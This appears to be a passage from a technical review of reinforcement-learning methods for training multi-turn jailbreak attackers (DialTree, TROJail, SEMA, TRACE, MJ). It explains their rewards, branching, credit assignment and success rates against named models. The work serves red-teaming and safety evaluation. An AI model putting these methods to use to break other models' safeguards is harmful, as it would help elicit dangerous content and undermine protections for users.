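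1. The attacker writes four alternative first messages, each of which starts a branch.
2. The target replies, and a safety classifier checks whether the reply is harmful. A branch ends when it succeeds.
3. The program removes unsuitable branches. From each one that remains, the attacker writes four alternative next messages.
4. This continues for up to five turns. Each path from the request to the end of a branch counts as one dialogue.

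Unrestricted growth would produce $4^5 = 1{,}024$ paths, so the program prunes the tree. It discards messages that lack either the reasoning or the attack itself, and messages that a classifier considers off topic. It also keeps at most 32 branches per turn, chosen at random. None of these rules depends on how well the attack is going, and the topic filter accepts messages that are neutral toward the request as well as those that clearly follow from it, so a harmless opening can survive.

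DialTree gives a dialogue a reward of 1 if the classifier's score for any turn exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Since a branch stops at its first success, this is nearly the same as scoring the last reply. There is no process reward.

### Masking the format

Broadcasting caused an unexpected problem in DialTree. The attacker has to separate its reasoning from its message with special markers. It learned to do this during fine-tuning but began to forget during reinforcement learning. When a dialogue fails, its negative advantage makes all of its text less likely, including markers that had nothing to do with the failure. Around 60% of early dialogues had negative advantages, so training repeatedly pushed down the probability of the markers.

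The remedy, adaptive masking, multiplies each token's term in the training objective by

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the token is a format marker and } A_i < 0, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With adaptive masking, the attacker still learns from the markers in successful dialogues, but failed dialogues no longer count against the markers. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. Without masking, nearly all dialogues contained a malformed message within 40 training steps, and the reward fell almost to zero. Masking the markers in every dialogue only delayed the problem, and nearly all dialogues were malformed after 60 steps. With adaptive masking, the share stayed below 50% for most of the training and the reward kept rising, so the attacker could learn even though many dialogues were still wasted.

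### What branching adds

For most of their ablations, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues used 200 training requests and two branches per message. The results below are averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, none of which was the training target. GPT-4o judged the replies, so the test didn't use the classifier that had supplied the reward.

| Version | Success rate, one attempt |
|---|---|
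| Full DialTree | 76.2% |
| No topic filter | 69.3% |
| Independent dialogues, with both filters | 66.3% |
| No format filter | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 53.2% |
| Branching without either filter | 51.2% |

Branching adds about 10 points when the filters are on. Without the filters, the trained attacker does slightly worse than it did before reinforcement learning. The filters therefore matter more than branching, which on its own appears to fill the training group with malformed and irrelevant conversations.

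The tree helps partly because it makes credit assignment more precise. Suppose the attacker writes two openings, A and B, with two follow-ups to each. One dialogue that starts with A succeeds and the other three fail. As in the earlier example, the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Opening A belongs to one success and one failure, so it receives +1.15 in total, while opening B receives −1.15. The failed follow-up to A receives −0.58. The update can therefore encourage a good opening while discouraging the bad message after it. If the four dialogues were independent, each opening would have only one follow-up, and a good opening followed by a bad message would get −0.58.

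DialTree does this without a separate per-turn formula. A shared message appears in several dialogues, and the update adds up their advantages. The more continuations a message has, the better their average result estimates its $Q^\pi$, the expected final reward defined in the previous section. MTSA also compares alternative messages at the same turn, but with only one continuation of each. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* uses branches more directly, sampling a new group of attempts from each state. It requires all attempts in a group to have the same number of turns, which doesn't suit an attacker that stops when it succeeds.

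Branching also requires fewer exchanges with the target. A complete tree with two branches per message and five turns yields 32 dialogues from $2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62$ exchanges, while 32 independent dialogues take 160. But the tree contains only two different openings, so the attacker tries fewer ways to begin. DialTree branches equally everywhere and trims at random, whereas *ATPO*, a method for training models in medical dialogue, handles this kind of trade-off by allocating more attempts to states where the value estimates are most uncertain.

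Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues also varied the size of the tree:

- **Branches per message.** Success rose as the number went from one to two to four. The dialogues also overlapped less in wording, with a score of 0.554 for one branch and 0.160 for four, where lower means more varied. With eight branches the score rose again to 0.269.
- **Dialogues per group.** Against Mistral-7B, success rose from 71.5% with groups of 8 to 86.5% with groups of 32.
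- **Turns.** Success increased up to five turns and declined slightly at seven.

They suggest that the decline at seven turns comes from a sparse, late reward. Another possible cause is that a group of 32 dialogues covers only a quarter of the 128 paths in a seven-turn tree with two branches per message.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Across five repeats of the main training, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 3 to 11 points, depending on which of five commercial models was attacked. Success also varied erratically with the number of training requests. Against GPT-4o, it was 77.5% after training on 200 requests, 51% with 500 and 59.5% with 1,200. The gain from branching is more convincing because it appeared against most of the ten models tested, with an average of about 9 points.

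### Whether process rewards bring back the first view

Like the turn-level reward of the first view, TROJail's harm reward scores a message by the harm in the immediate reply. Park and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including TROJail, for relying on hand-crafted rewards or coarse signals. The concern is that the attacker will again learn to seek immediate harm at the expense of preparation.

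Two features reduce that risk. A message gets credit for the process rewards of later turns as well as its own, so a harmless opening can benefit from what it makes possible. The process advantage also has a weight of only 0.1, but it is a sum over up to five turns, so it can become large enough to change which dialogue the update favours.

Suppose there are four dialogues of five turns each, with the relevance reward left out for simplicity. In the first, the replies score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the second, every reply scores 0.8, which is below TROJail's success threshold of 0.9. In the other two, every reply scores 0. The outcome advantage is 1.21 for the first dialogue and 0.77 for the second. Adding the process advantage gives their opening messages 1.14 and 1.48, so the update reinforces the opening of the unsuccessful dialogue more strongly. Such cases may be rare, because the judge's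 scores usually stay low until the end, but they show that a small weight doesn't guarantee that the outcome decides which opening is reinforced more.

The relevance reward rests on a different assumption, that a good attack approaches its subject steadily, but some attacks don't. Park and colleagues describe AMA, a prompted method that keeps the whole conversation harmless and changes direction only in the final turn. An attacker trained with the relevance reward would earn less for the middle of such a conversation, even if the attack succeeded.

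The results also depend on how that reward is calculated. When Xiong and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with an unnormalised measure, TROJail's average success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.6% to 71.3%, below the 79.2% achieved with the outcome reward alone. A different embedding model raised it to 84.1%. Both changes are larger than the 1.4 percentage points gained by adding the process rewards on that target.

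The first view's assumptions return here in a weaker form, and they clearly help on Gemma. The harm reward accounts for most of TROJail's gain there, which suggests that immediate harm is a useful signal when the final result is also rewarded. DialTree instead uses branching to get more out of the outcome reward, though its topic filter is also a designer's assumption. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues propose adding process rewards to DialTree, particularly for longer conversations. That would test whether rewarding intermediate turns still helps an attacker that can already compare several endings for the same opening.

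## Third view: write the whole conversation before it starts

The multi-turn attackers described so far read the target's latest reply before they write their next message, an approach known as closed-loop attack. In open-loop attack, the attacker reads only the harmful request and writes all its messages at once. A program then sends them to the target one by one, whatever the target replies. In the earlier notation, a closed-loop attacker samples each message from

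$$x_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}),$$

while an open-loop attacker samples the whole plan from

$$(x_1, \dots, x_T) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0).$$

The target still sees the full conversation, so early messages can still prepare the ground for later ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues developed the main trained attacker of this kind in *SEMA* (ICLR 2026). They trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to write plans of up to seven messages. A short warm-start stage first teaches the attacker to write usable plans instead of refusing. GRPO then improves it with an outcome reward based only on the target's last reply, as in the second view.

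### The case for planning ahead

Planning in advance gives the attacker less to explore. Suppose it chooses among three messages at each of five turns, which makes $3^5 = 243$ plans. If the target can answer each of the first four messages in three ways, each plan can lead to 81 different conversations, so a closed-loop attacker has 19,683 conversations to explore. The open-loop space is smaller only because it excludes every strategy that depends on a reply. An ideal closed-loop attacker would do at least as well as an open-loop one, since it could ignore the replies. The argument for planning in advance is therefore that a small model may learn more from a limited number of attempts when it has less to explore.

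Writing an attack without interacting with the target is also faster. SEMA produced attacks for HarmBench's 159 requests in 25 seconds, while Crescendo took six minutes. The time saved is smaller in training, because the program still has to test each plan on the target, and reinforcement learning used 34,944 plans.

The third argument concerns intent drift, in which a conversation gradually moves from the harmful request to something harmless or irrelevant. A target often deflects a request by offering a safer version of it, and an attacker that builds on this reply may move to the safer subject too. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a conversation that begins with breaking into someone's computer ends with the ethics of hacking, so the attack fails even though the target never refuses.

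Prompted attackers seem prone to this. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that softened its own objective unless its instructions ruled this out. For example, it would turn a request to argue for a position into a request to rebut it. In their later work on SEMA-Auto, Feng and colleagues found that after an untrained closed-loop attacker got a near miss (a reply scored between 0.7 and 0.9), the next reply scored lower 65.7% of the time and higher 23.1% of the time. Some decline is likely after any unusually high-scoring reply, but they also found that the attacker tended to repeat the same message almost unchanged.

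### A reward against drift

SEMA's reward combines three scores, which GPT-4.1-mini assigned during training. Each runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Alignment} \times (\text{Risk} + \text{Detail}).$$

Alignment measures how well the last reply answers the original request. Risk measures how harmful or illegal its content is, and detail measures how thorough and specific it is. The first and third rows below use scores from examples in the judge's instructions, and the others are invented for illustration.

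| Last reply | Alignment | Risk | Detail | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, specific answer to the request | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Vague answer to the request | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Long essay on the ethics of the request | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Harmful answer to a different request | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Thorough but harmless reply on the right subject | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

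Because the alignment score multiplies the other two, a reply on the wrong subject gets almost no reward, however harmful or detailed it is. Without the alignment score, the essay on ethics would get 0.50. The risk score favours harmful answers over safe ones on the same subject, and the detail score keeps the attacker from learning to elicit only a brief or empty agreement to help.

The reward adds risk and detail, so a reply can score on either without the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who adapted this reward for their own attacker, describe it as requiring a reply to be on-topic and either harmful or detailed. The attacker therefore gets partial rewards to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. The drawback is that a harmless reply can earn up to 0.5 if the judge considers it well aligned, whereas multiplying all three scores would give it zero.

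Feng and colleagues tested the reward by removing parts of it. They used a small attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, and averaged its success on AdvBench over three targets. Without the alignment score, success fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, although the targets refused less often. When the reward checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, which the targets never refused, and no attack succeeded.

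Both of these attackers drifted even though they planned in advance. So did ActorAttack, Feng and colleagues' best example of drift in a rival method. Against gpt-oss-20b, it avoided refusal on 88.3% of AdvBench requests but succeeded on only 6.5%. Feng and colleagues had switched off the part of ActorAttack that revises messages in response to replies, so the target's deflections can't have caused the drift. Writing the messages in advance removes one cause of drift, but the alignment score appears to account for most of the reduction in drift.

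### Results

For the main results, Llama-3.1-8B was both the attacker and the training target, and the training requests were 80% of AdvBench. The table compares this attacker with Crescendo on a single attempt, counting only the last reply. GPT-4o-mini judged the AdvBench replies, and HarmBench's classifier judged the others. For gpt-oss-20b, SEMA's attacker was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Target | SEMA, AdvBench | Crescendo, AdvBench | SEMA, HarmBench | Crescendo, HarmBench |
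|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.9% | 36.0% | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 35.2% | 70.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.3% | 48.5% | 79.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 37.9% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.0% | 21.2% | 39.0% | 35.2% |

SEMA is far ahead on the first four targets, but its lead on gpt-oss-20b shrinks to about 4 points on HarmBench. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two attackers tie there at 15.1%.

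The choice of judge also matters on the easier targets. Averaged over the first three targets, SEMA's success rate on HarmBench is 75.0% with HarmBench's classifier and 48.7% with GPT-4o-mini, the stricter judge. The strongest single-message baseline, ADV-LLM, falls from 55.1% to 43.2%, so SEMA's lead shrinks from about 20 points to 5.5. Under the stricter judge, ADV-LLM does better than SEMA on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, although it had the advantage of training on HarmBench.

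Reinforcement learning contributed a great deal to SEMA's success. Feng and colleagues also trained the same kind of attacker on its own scored plans for three rounds, either to imitate the successful plans or, with DPO, to prefer them to the failed ones. Average success on AdvBench was 31.0% with imitation and 23.3% with DPO, compared with 80.1% for SEMA. This tests DPO more directly than Siren did, because the attacker itself wrote the rejected plans. However, it compares whole plans, so it provides little evidence about DPO on single messages.

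Other ablations varied the conditions of training:

- **Turn limit.** Among limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns, a 3-billion-parameter attacker did best with 7. Feng and colleagues suspect that so small a model can't reliably write good ten-message plans.
- **Training target.** Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with the better-defended Llama-3.1-8B raised the same attacker's average success from 67.5% to 79.0% on AdvBench and from 54.5% to 73.2% on HarmBench.
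- **Reward judge.** Using GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4.1-mini to compute the reward added 2.8 points on AdvBench. On HarmBench it added 3.6 points according to HarmBench's classifier, but nothing according to GPT-4o-mini.

The ablations don't include a closed-loop version of SEMA, so they can't show how much planning in advance contributed.

### Whether reading the replies helps

An open-loop attacker can't change its plan when an early message goes wrong. Suppose the target refuses the second message in 30% of dialogues, and a plan succeeds 80% of the time without that refusal but only 20% of the time after it. The plan succeeds 62% of the time overall. An attacker that could change course and succeed in half of the refused dialogues would succeed 71% of the time overall. A plan can partly guard against refusals by asking for the same thing in several ways, but it uses those turns whether or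 not the target refuses.

The original comparison didn't give SEMA's adaptive competitors a fair chance to use this advantage. Feng and colleagues ran most of them against GPT-4.1-mini, and X-Teaming against GPT-4o, then extracted the attackers' messages and replayed them against every target. A message written in answer to GPT-4.1-mini might therefore follow a different reply from Llama. Even when GPT-4.1-mini was the target, its replies could change in the replay because it samples them at random.

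Feng and colleagues later ran the same competing attacks live for the SEMA-Auto paper. Against Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, X-Teaming rose from 24.2% to 46.5%, but Crescendo fell from 35.2% to 33.8%. SEMA scored 79.0%, well ahead of both. The attacker models and reply lengths also changed between the two papers, so the replay may not explain all of X-Teaming's gain. Adaptive attacks use feedback from earlier turns in different ways, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, so a replay may weaken some more than others.

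But these rivals are prompted, so SEMA's lead over them could come from training alone. Comparisons with trained closed-loop attackers are more informative. The next table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B, which all three attackers trained against. It also shows averages over the four heavily safeguarded models from the first section, with a separate attacker trained against each model. The judges are the same as before.

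| Attacker | Reads replies | Llama, AdvBench | Llama, HarmBench | Four models, AdvBench | Four models, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | No | 79.0% | 73.0% | 61.0% | 45.8% |
| He and colleagues | Yes | 62.9% | 77.4% | 10.6% | 31.2% |
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 77.5% | 77.4% | 67.0% | 59.6% |

SEMA beats He and colleagues' closed-loop attacker in three of the four columns, so reading the replies is clearly not enough by itself. SEMA-Auto is about level with SEMA on Llama but 14 points ahead on the safeguarded models with HarmBench requests, which neither had trained on. It uses the same reward formula as SEMA, which suggests a closed-loop attacker can avoid drift when its reward discourages drifting. Bullwinkel and colleagues' closed-loop attacker also beat SEMA on HarmBench and came close on AdvBench, but they tested on GPT-4.1, which only their attacker had trained against.

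Besides having access to the target's replies, SEMA-Auto has a stronger reward judge than SEMA and learns when to stop. Stopping may explain much of the difference in their results. Across five targets on HarmBench, the last reply to SEMA was a success 67.4% of the time, but at least one of the seven replies was a success 83.8% of the time. For SEMA-Auto, the figures are 82.2% and 88.8%. Counting every reply gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, but the gap suggests that SEMA often succeeds and then asks again, sometimes ending with a worse reply. (A later section discusses how early its first success comes.) An open-loop attacker may therefore lose as much by failing to notice a success as by failing to recover from a refusal.

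### Whether a plan solves the credit problem

Formally, an open-loop attacker takes one action, the whole plan, and receives one reward. It makes no later decisions, so there seems to be no credit to divide. This does fix the comparison problem from the first section, in which dialogues on the same request soon reach different situations. All plans in a GRPO group start from the same state, the request, so their average score is a fair baseline for each.

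But a plan is still a series of messages, and the gradient of its log-probability separates into one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid x_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

GRPO multiplies every term by the plan's single advantage, which amounts to broadcasting and has the drawbacks described earlier. Because a plan doesn't stop at its first success, training can discourage a message that got the target to comply at turn four if the target then refuses at turn seven. The reward is also noisy, because the same plan may succeed in one run and fail in another, depending on replies the attacker never sees.

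SEMA's plans are consistent with the credit problem remaining unsolved. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker often uses every available turn, including turns that add nothing, and in one of their published examples all seven messages repeat nearly the same question. The reward has no penalty for length, so extra messages don't lower the attacker's reward unless they spoil the last reply.

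A fixed plan would make it easy to measure what each message contributes, because the attacker wouldn't rewrite later messages when one is removed. A program could leave one message out, send the others unchanged and compare the final scores. SEMA's training doesn't include this test.

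## Fourth view: give each turn its own share of the credit

He and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on dialogues from a closed-loop attacker, deleting one turn at a time to find out which turns a success had depended on. They built a training method called TRACE on the result. TRACE still starts from the outcome of the dialogue, but it gives each turn its own advantage instead of giving them all the same one. Park and colleagues do the same in MJ, but they calculate the advantage by comparing each turn with the same turn in other dialogues.

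### Deleting one turn at a time

He and colleagues tested each turn before the last as follows.

1. The program replaces the turn's message and reply with a note that a round of dialogue is missing.
2. It leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged, including the attacker's last message.
3. The target answers that last message again.
4. The judge scores the new reply, and the program checks whether the outcome has changed.

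| Original dialogue | Outcome changed | Outcome stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 47.1% of turns (necessary) | 52.9% of turns (redundant) |
| Failure | 5.9% of turns (had blocked a success) | 94.1% of turns (neutral) |

If these figures are right, about half of the earlier turns rewarded by broadcasting in a successful dialogue made no difference to the final reply.

The test has several weaknesses, and He and colleagues describe it as an approximation. One weakness is that turns may matter only in combination. Suppose two turns supply the same background, and the target complies if it has seen either. Deleting one changes nothing, so the test counts both as redundant, although deleting both would make the attack fail. If the target complies only after seeing both, deleting either makes the attack fail, so each turn gets full credit. A Shapley value, which averages a turn's effect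 over every combination of the other turns, would handle both cases. But a five-turn dialogue has 16 combinations of earlier turns, so it would need 15 new replies instead of four.

Each verdict also rests on a single new reply. With ordinary sampling, the target might comply once and refuse the next time. He and colleagues set the target's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely word at each step, so repeating the test should give much the same reply. Even so, the note about a missing round is unusual in a conversation, and a small change to the transcript could make a borderline target refuse instead of comply. Some of the 47.1% may be accidents of this kind. Replacing the turn with harmless small talk, or sampling several replies at a normal temperature, would give a more reliable figure.

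The test can also miss a turn's influence on the attacker. If the attacker's last message uses a detail from the second reply, that detail remains in the message when the second turn is removed. The turn may then look redundant, although the attacker couldn't have written the last message without it.

The 94.1% figure is the hardest to interpret. If an attack failed because it lacked preparation, deleting a turn can't add any. If two messages each made the target more likely to refuse, removing one leaves the other. The last message may also have been too blunt or too harmless to succeed. "Neutral" therefore means only that removing the turn would not have made the attack succeed. For this reason, TRACE uses deletion to divide the credit for successes and a different rule to divide the blame for failures.

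### How TRACE divides credit and blame

TRACE starts from the dialogue's ordinary GRPO advantage, $A_i$, and adjusts it for each turn:

$$A_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,A_i - p_{i,t}.$$

The weight $m_{i,t}$ sets the turn's share of the outcome advantage, and $p_{i,t}$ is a small penalty applied if the target refused at that turn. The weights average 1 over the dialogue, so they redistribute the advantage among turns without changing the average per turn.

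**After a success**, the program measures how far the judge's score fell when it deleted each turn. It standardises these drops within the dialogue, which gives a value $z_t$ for each turn, and converts them into weights:

$$m_t = 0.6 + 0.4\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}.$$

The test doesn't cover the last message, which gets a weight of 1. Suppose a four-turn attack succeeds, and deleting the first turn lowers the score by 0.9 while deleting the second or third has no effect. The weights are then 1.57, 0.72, 0.72 and 1. The two redundant turns keep most of their credit, which is a sensible precaution because the test is imprecise.

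As with GRPO's advantages, standardising hides how large the differences are, so drops of 0.02, 0 and 0 would produce exactly the same weights.

TRACE requires little extra computation. A five-turn success needs four new replies, but many successes end within two turns, and TRACE skips those. During training, He and colleagues counted an average of 3.16 calls to gpt-oss-20b per dialogue, compared with 3.08 for GRPO with broadcasting.

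**After a failure**, the program compares the attacker's messages with those in successful dialogues against the same target, collected in a preliminary GRPO run. A safety classifier labels each message safe, controversial or unsafe. In successful dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of unsafe messages rose from 14% at the first turn to 80% at the fifth. With gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 2% to 46%. Failed dialogues tended to depart from this pattern by becoming harmful too early or staying harmless too long.

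Let $q_{t,\ell}$ be the share of successful dialogues whose message at turn $t$ had label $\ell$. A message with label $\ell_t$ gets the penalty

$$B_t = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{\ell} q_{t,\ell}^2 - q_{t,\ell_t}\right).$$

The sum of squares is large when most successes share one label and smaller when the labels are mixed, so a message is penalised only if its label was clearly unusual at that turn. For Qwen's first turn, the shares are 0.78 safe, 0.08 controversial and 0.14 unsafe, and their squares sum to 0.63. A safe message gets no penalty, and an unsafe one gets a penalty of 0.49. A second penalty, added to $B_t$, applies to messages whose meaning is unusually far from the original request.

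The weight is then $0.6 + 0.4\,B_t/\bar{B}$, where $\bar{B}$ is the average penalty in the dialogue. If a five-turn attack fails and only its first message has a penalty, that message gets a weight of 2.6 and the others get 0.6. The advantage of a failed dialogue is normally negative, so the first message gets more than four times as much blame as any other.

This rule rests on correlation. Successful dialogues usually begin with safe messages, but an unsafe opening may not have caused a particular failure. The patterns also come from an attacker trained by broadcasting, so the rule may discourage good tactics that this attacker rarely used.

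The second penalty doesn't require messages to move closer to the request over time, because He and colleagues found no strong trend of that kind in successful dialogues. They present this as a challenge to TROJail's relevance reward, but TROJail measures the meaning of the target's replies, while He and colleagues measured the attacker's messages, so both patterns could be real.

**After a refusal**, the turn that caused it gets the extra penalty $p_{i,t}$, whether or not the attack later succeeds. The penalty is larger for early refusals than for late ones. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded after a refusal in the first two turns, though attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover. The penalty is separate from the weights that average 1, so it lowers the dialogue's total advantage.

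The weights are always positive, so apart from the refusal penalty, TRACE changes how strongly the update reinforces or discourages a message, but not which of the two it does. In the first section's example, a dialogue went well until a clumsy fifth message. TRACE still discourages the four good messages, though perhaps less than broadcasting would.

### MJ: the present reward and what follows

MJ can give two turns of the same dialogue advantages with opposite signs. It uses the judge's score for every reply to compare the dialogue, from each turn onward, with the rest of its group.

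Let $R_{i,t}$ be the remaining return of dialogue $i$, meaning the sum of its rewards from turn $t$ to the end. With a discount factor of 1, as in MJ's experiments, this is the present reward plus the remaining return from the next turn:

$$R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + R_{i,t+1}.$$

The group's averages at each turn, written with a bar, add up in the same way:

$$\bar{R}_t = \bar{r}_t + \bar{R}_{t+1}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

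$$R_{i,t} - \bar{R}_t = (r_{i,t} - \bar{r}_t) + (R_{i,t+1} - \bar{R}_{t+1}).$$

A dialogue's lead over its group from turn $t$ onward is therefore its lead at that turn plus its lead afterwards. Park and colleagues divide each part by its standard deviation across the group to get a present credit $I_{i,t}$ and a future credit $F_{i,t}$, which they combine in two ways.

The fixed weighting is $I_{i,t} + \alpha F_{i,t}$, where the designer chooses $\alpha$, normally 1. The adaptive weighting standardises the whole remaining return instead:

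$$\frac{R_{i,t} - \bar{R}_t}{\sigma^R_t} = \frac{\sigma^r_t}{\sigma^R_t}\,I_{i,t} + \frac{\sigma^R_{t+1}}{\sigma^R_t}\,F_{i,t}.$$

Here $\sigma^r_t$ is the standard deviation of the rewards at turn $t$, and $\sigma^R_t$ is that of the remaining returns. The part that varies more across the group automatically has more influence. At the last turn, both weightings reduce to the present credit because no turns follow.

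Neither version needs extra replies from the target or a second neural network. Calculating the advantages takes a few milliseconds in a training step of about two and a half minutes.

### Earlier rewards in later turns

The same algebra shows what goes wrong when a program adds up the rewards of all the turns and broadcasts the result. For any turn $t$, a dialogue's total lead splits into what came before and what came after:

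$$R_{i,1} - \bar{R}_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{t-1}(r_{i,k} - \bar{r}_k) + (R_{i,t} - \bar{R}_t).$$

The sum on the right contains only rewards from before the attacker wrote message $t$, so that message can't have affected them. Broadcasting still includes them in the message's advantage.

Take a group of two dialogues, A and B, with two turns each.

| | Dialogue A | Dialogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at turn 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
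| Reward at turn 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Advantage from broadcasting, both turns | +1 | −1 |
| MJ's advantage at turn 2 | −1 | +1 |

Broadcasting reinforces A's second message, which drew a nearly harmless reply, and discourages B's, which drew a fairly harmful one. This happens because A's lead of 0.7 at the first turn outweighs its deficit of 0.5 at the second. Scoring each message only on what follows it would instead discourage A's second message and reinforce B's.

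Park and colleagues derive the general condition for such a reversal: one dialogue must be further ahead before the turn than it is behind from that turn onward. They note that this applies to the advantages in a particular group. Over many dialogues, the earlier rewards should largely cancel out, as the credit for a pointless message does, because the attacker's next message doesn't change them.

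The argument also applies only when intermediate turns have rewards. Under a pure outcome reward, there are no earlier rewards to remove, so the remaining return is the same at every turn and MJ's adaptive weighting becomes ordinary broadcasting. The decomposition can't identify which messages mattered from the final score alone. Its extra information comes from the judge's scores for intermediate replies, which the first view also uses. Unlike the first view, MJ can give a harmless opening credit for the harmful replies that follow it.

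Scoring every turn also changes the attacker's goal. The sum of rewards favours dialogues in which the target gives harmful replies early and keeps giving them. In the example, A has the higher total, but B ends with the more harmful reply, so an outcome reward would give B the positive advantage at both turns. Whether A's opening was better depends on whether a harmful reply at any turn counts as a success.

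### Fixed or adaptive weights

MJ's two weightings give the first turn of this example different credit. A has the higher present reward but the lower future reward, so its present credit is +1 and its future credit is −1. B's credits are the reverse. With $\alpha = 1$, the fixed weighting adds each dialogue's two credits to get 0, so neither opening is reinforced. The adaptive weighting compares the totals, 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, and gives A +1 and B −1.

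The adaptive weighting matches the stated goal of maximising total reward. The fixed weighting standardises A's lead of 0.7 and its later deficit of 0.5 separately, so they count equally. This can be a serious problem at early turns, where the judge's scores often barely differ. Suppose one opening draws a reply scored 0.02 and leads to nothing, while another draws a reply scored 0 and leads to a full success. The fixed weighting again gives both openings 0. The adaptive weighting gives the useless opening −1 and the successful one +1.

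Park and colleagues also calculate how strongly a dialogue's first-turn advantage responds to a small change in its first reward. Averaged over a group of $G$ dialogues, the response is

$$\frac{G-2}{G\,\sigma^r_1} \quad\text{for the fixed weighting, and}\quad \frac{G-2}{G\,\sigma^R_1} \quad\text{for the adaptive one.}$$

Total returns usually vary more than first rewards, so the fixed weighting is the more sensitive of the two. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for first rewards and 0.4 for total returns, the fixed weighting is four times as sensitive.

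The example of A and B is unusual in this respect because their early and late differences mostly cancel, so the totals vary less than the first rewards. The formula also gives a response of zero for a group of two, since two different numbers always standardise to +1 and −1, however close they are. MJ trains with groups of ten, where the size of a lead does affect the advantage. The next section covers how much either weighting improves an attacker in practice.

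### Whether the same turn is the same situation

MJ's comparison is exact at the first turn, because every dialogue in the group starts from the same request. At later turns the comparison is inexact because the histories differ, as described in the first section. MJ leaves out the rewards that earlier turns earned, but a later turn's credit still depends on how good a position those turns created.

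Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, analyse this problem for agents that use tools over many turns. Let $V^\pi(s_t)$ be the expected final reward in state $s_t$ before the agent chooses its next action. The difference between a final reward and the average then has three parts:

$$R_i - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R_i - Q^\pi(s_t, x_t)}_{\text{later chance}} + \underbrace{Q^\pi(s_t, x_t) - V^\pi(s_t)}_{\text{effect of the message}} + \underbrace{V^\pi(s_t) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{position}}.$$

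Only the middle part measures the quality of the message. Suppose half of a group's dialogues have reached a friendly target and have an 80% chance of success, while the other half have met a refusal and have a 20% chance. The group's average is 50%. In a friendly dialogue, the attacker writes a poor message that lowers the chance from 80% to 60%. In a refused one, it writes a good message that raises the chance from 20% to 40%. The poor message still scores 10 points above the group's average, and the good one scores 10 points below it.

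Li, Cao and colleagues call this a bias, and for any given state it is one. But the position is the same whichever message the attacker chooses there, so its effect should average out over training, as the effects of irrelevant messages and earlier rewards do. By this argument, comparing the same turn across different histories gives individual messages too much or too little credit, but doesn't systematically penalize good ones.

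Real training doesn't always match the theory. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) follows a small model trained with a broadcast outcome reward to solve maths problems using tools. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a reference without tools, while a growing share of its tool calls failed to run. Unsuccessful attempts contained more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, partly because the model tended to try again after an error. The total credit for tool calls was therefore negative in most batches, and even calls that had worked were penalised. An attacker's attempts to recover from a refusal could be penalised in the same way, since they probably occur more often in dialogues that fail.

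### Finding comparable turns

One solution is to compare only turns that occur in the same state. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated household chores and online shopping, where an agent often returns to the same room or page. But two agents in the same place may have arrived by different routes, so the paper used comparisons between steps with identical histories as a reference. Broadcast advantages were far from this reference. Advantages computed by matching only the current state were closer but still clearly off.

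Steps with identical histories were rare, though, and their groups were small, which makes the estimates noisy. He, Feng and colleagues therefore compare each step with several groups, from those that share only its current state to those that share more of its history, and give the closer matches more weight. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar scheme, in which a step with no match gives no signal. In a jailbreak dialogue, nearly every step after the first would have no match, because two conversations almost never contain the same text. Park and colleagues give this as their reason for matching steps by turn number instead.

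Looser matching is possible if the task produces something else to compare. *Self-Credit* (2026) treats two searches by a research agent as the same action if the documents they find overlap enough, even if the queries are worded differently. A jailbreak attacker has no such documents to compare. The closest equivalent might be to group dialogues by whether the target has refused yet, which would at least separate the friendly and refused positions in the example above.

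Branching creates matching histories instead of searching for them. Li, Cao and colleagues return to each turn of a finished attempt, sample several alternative messages from the same state and continue each one to the end. This removes the position term completely, leaving the effect of the message and later chance. DialTree's branches do part of this for jailbreak attackers.

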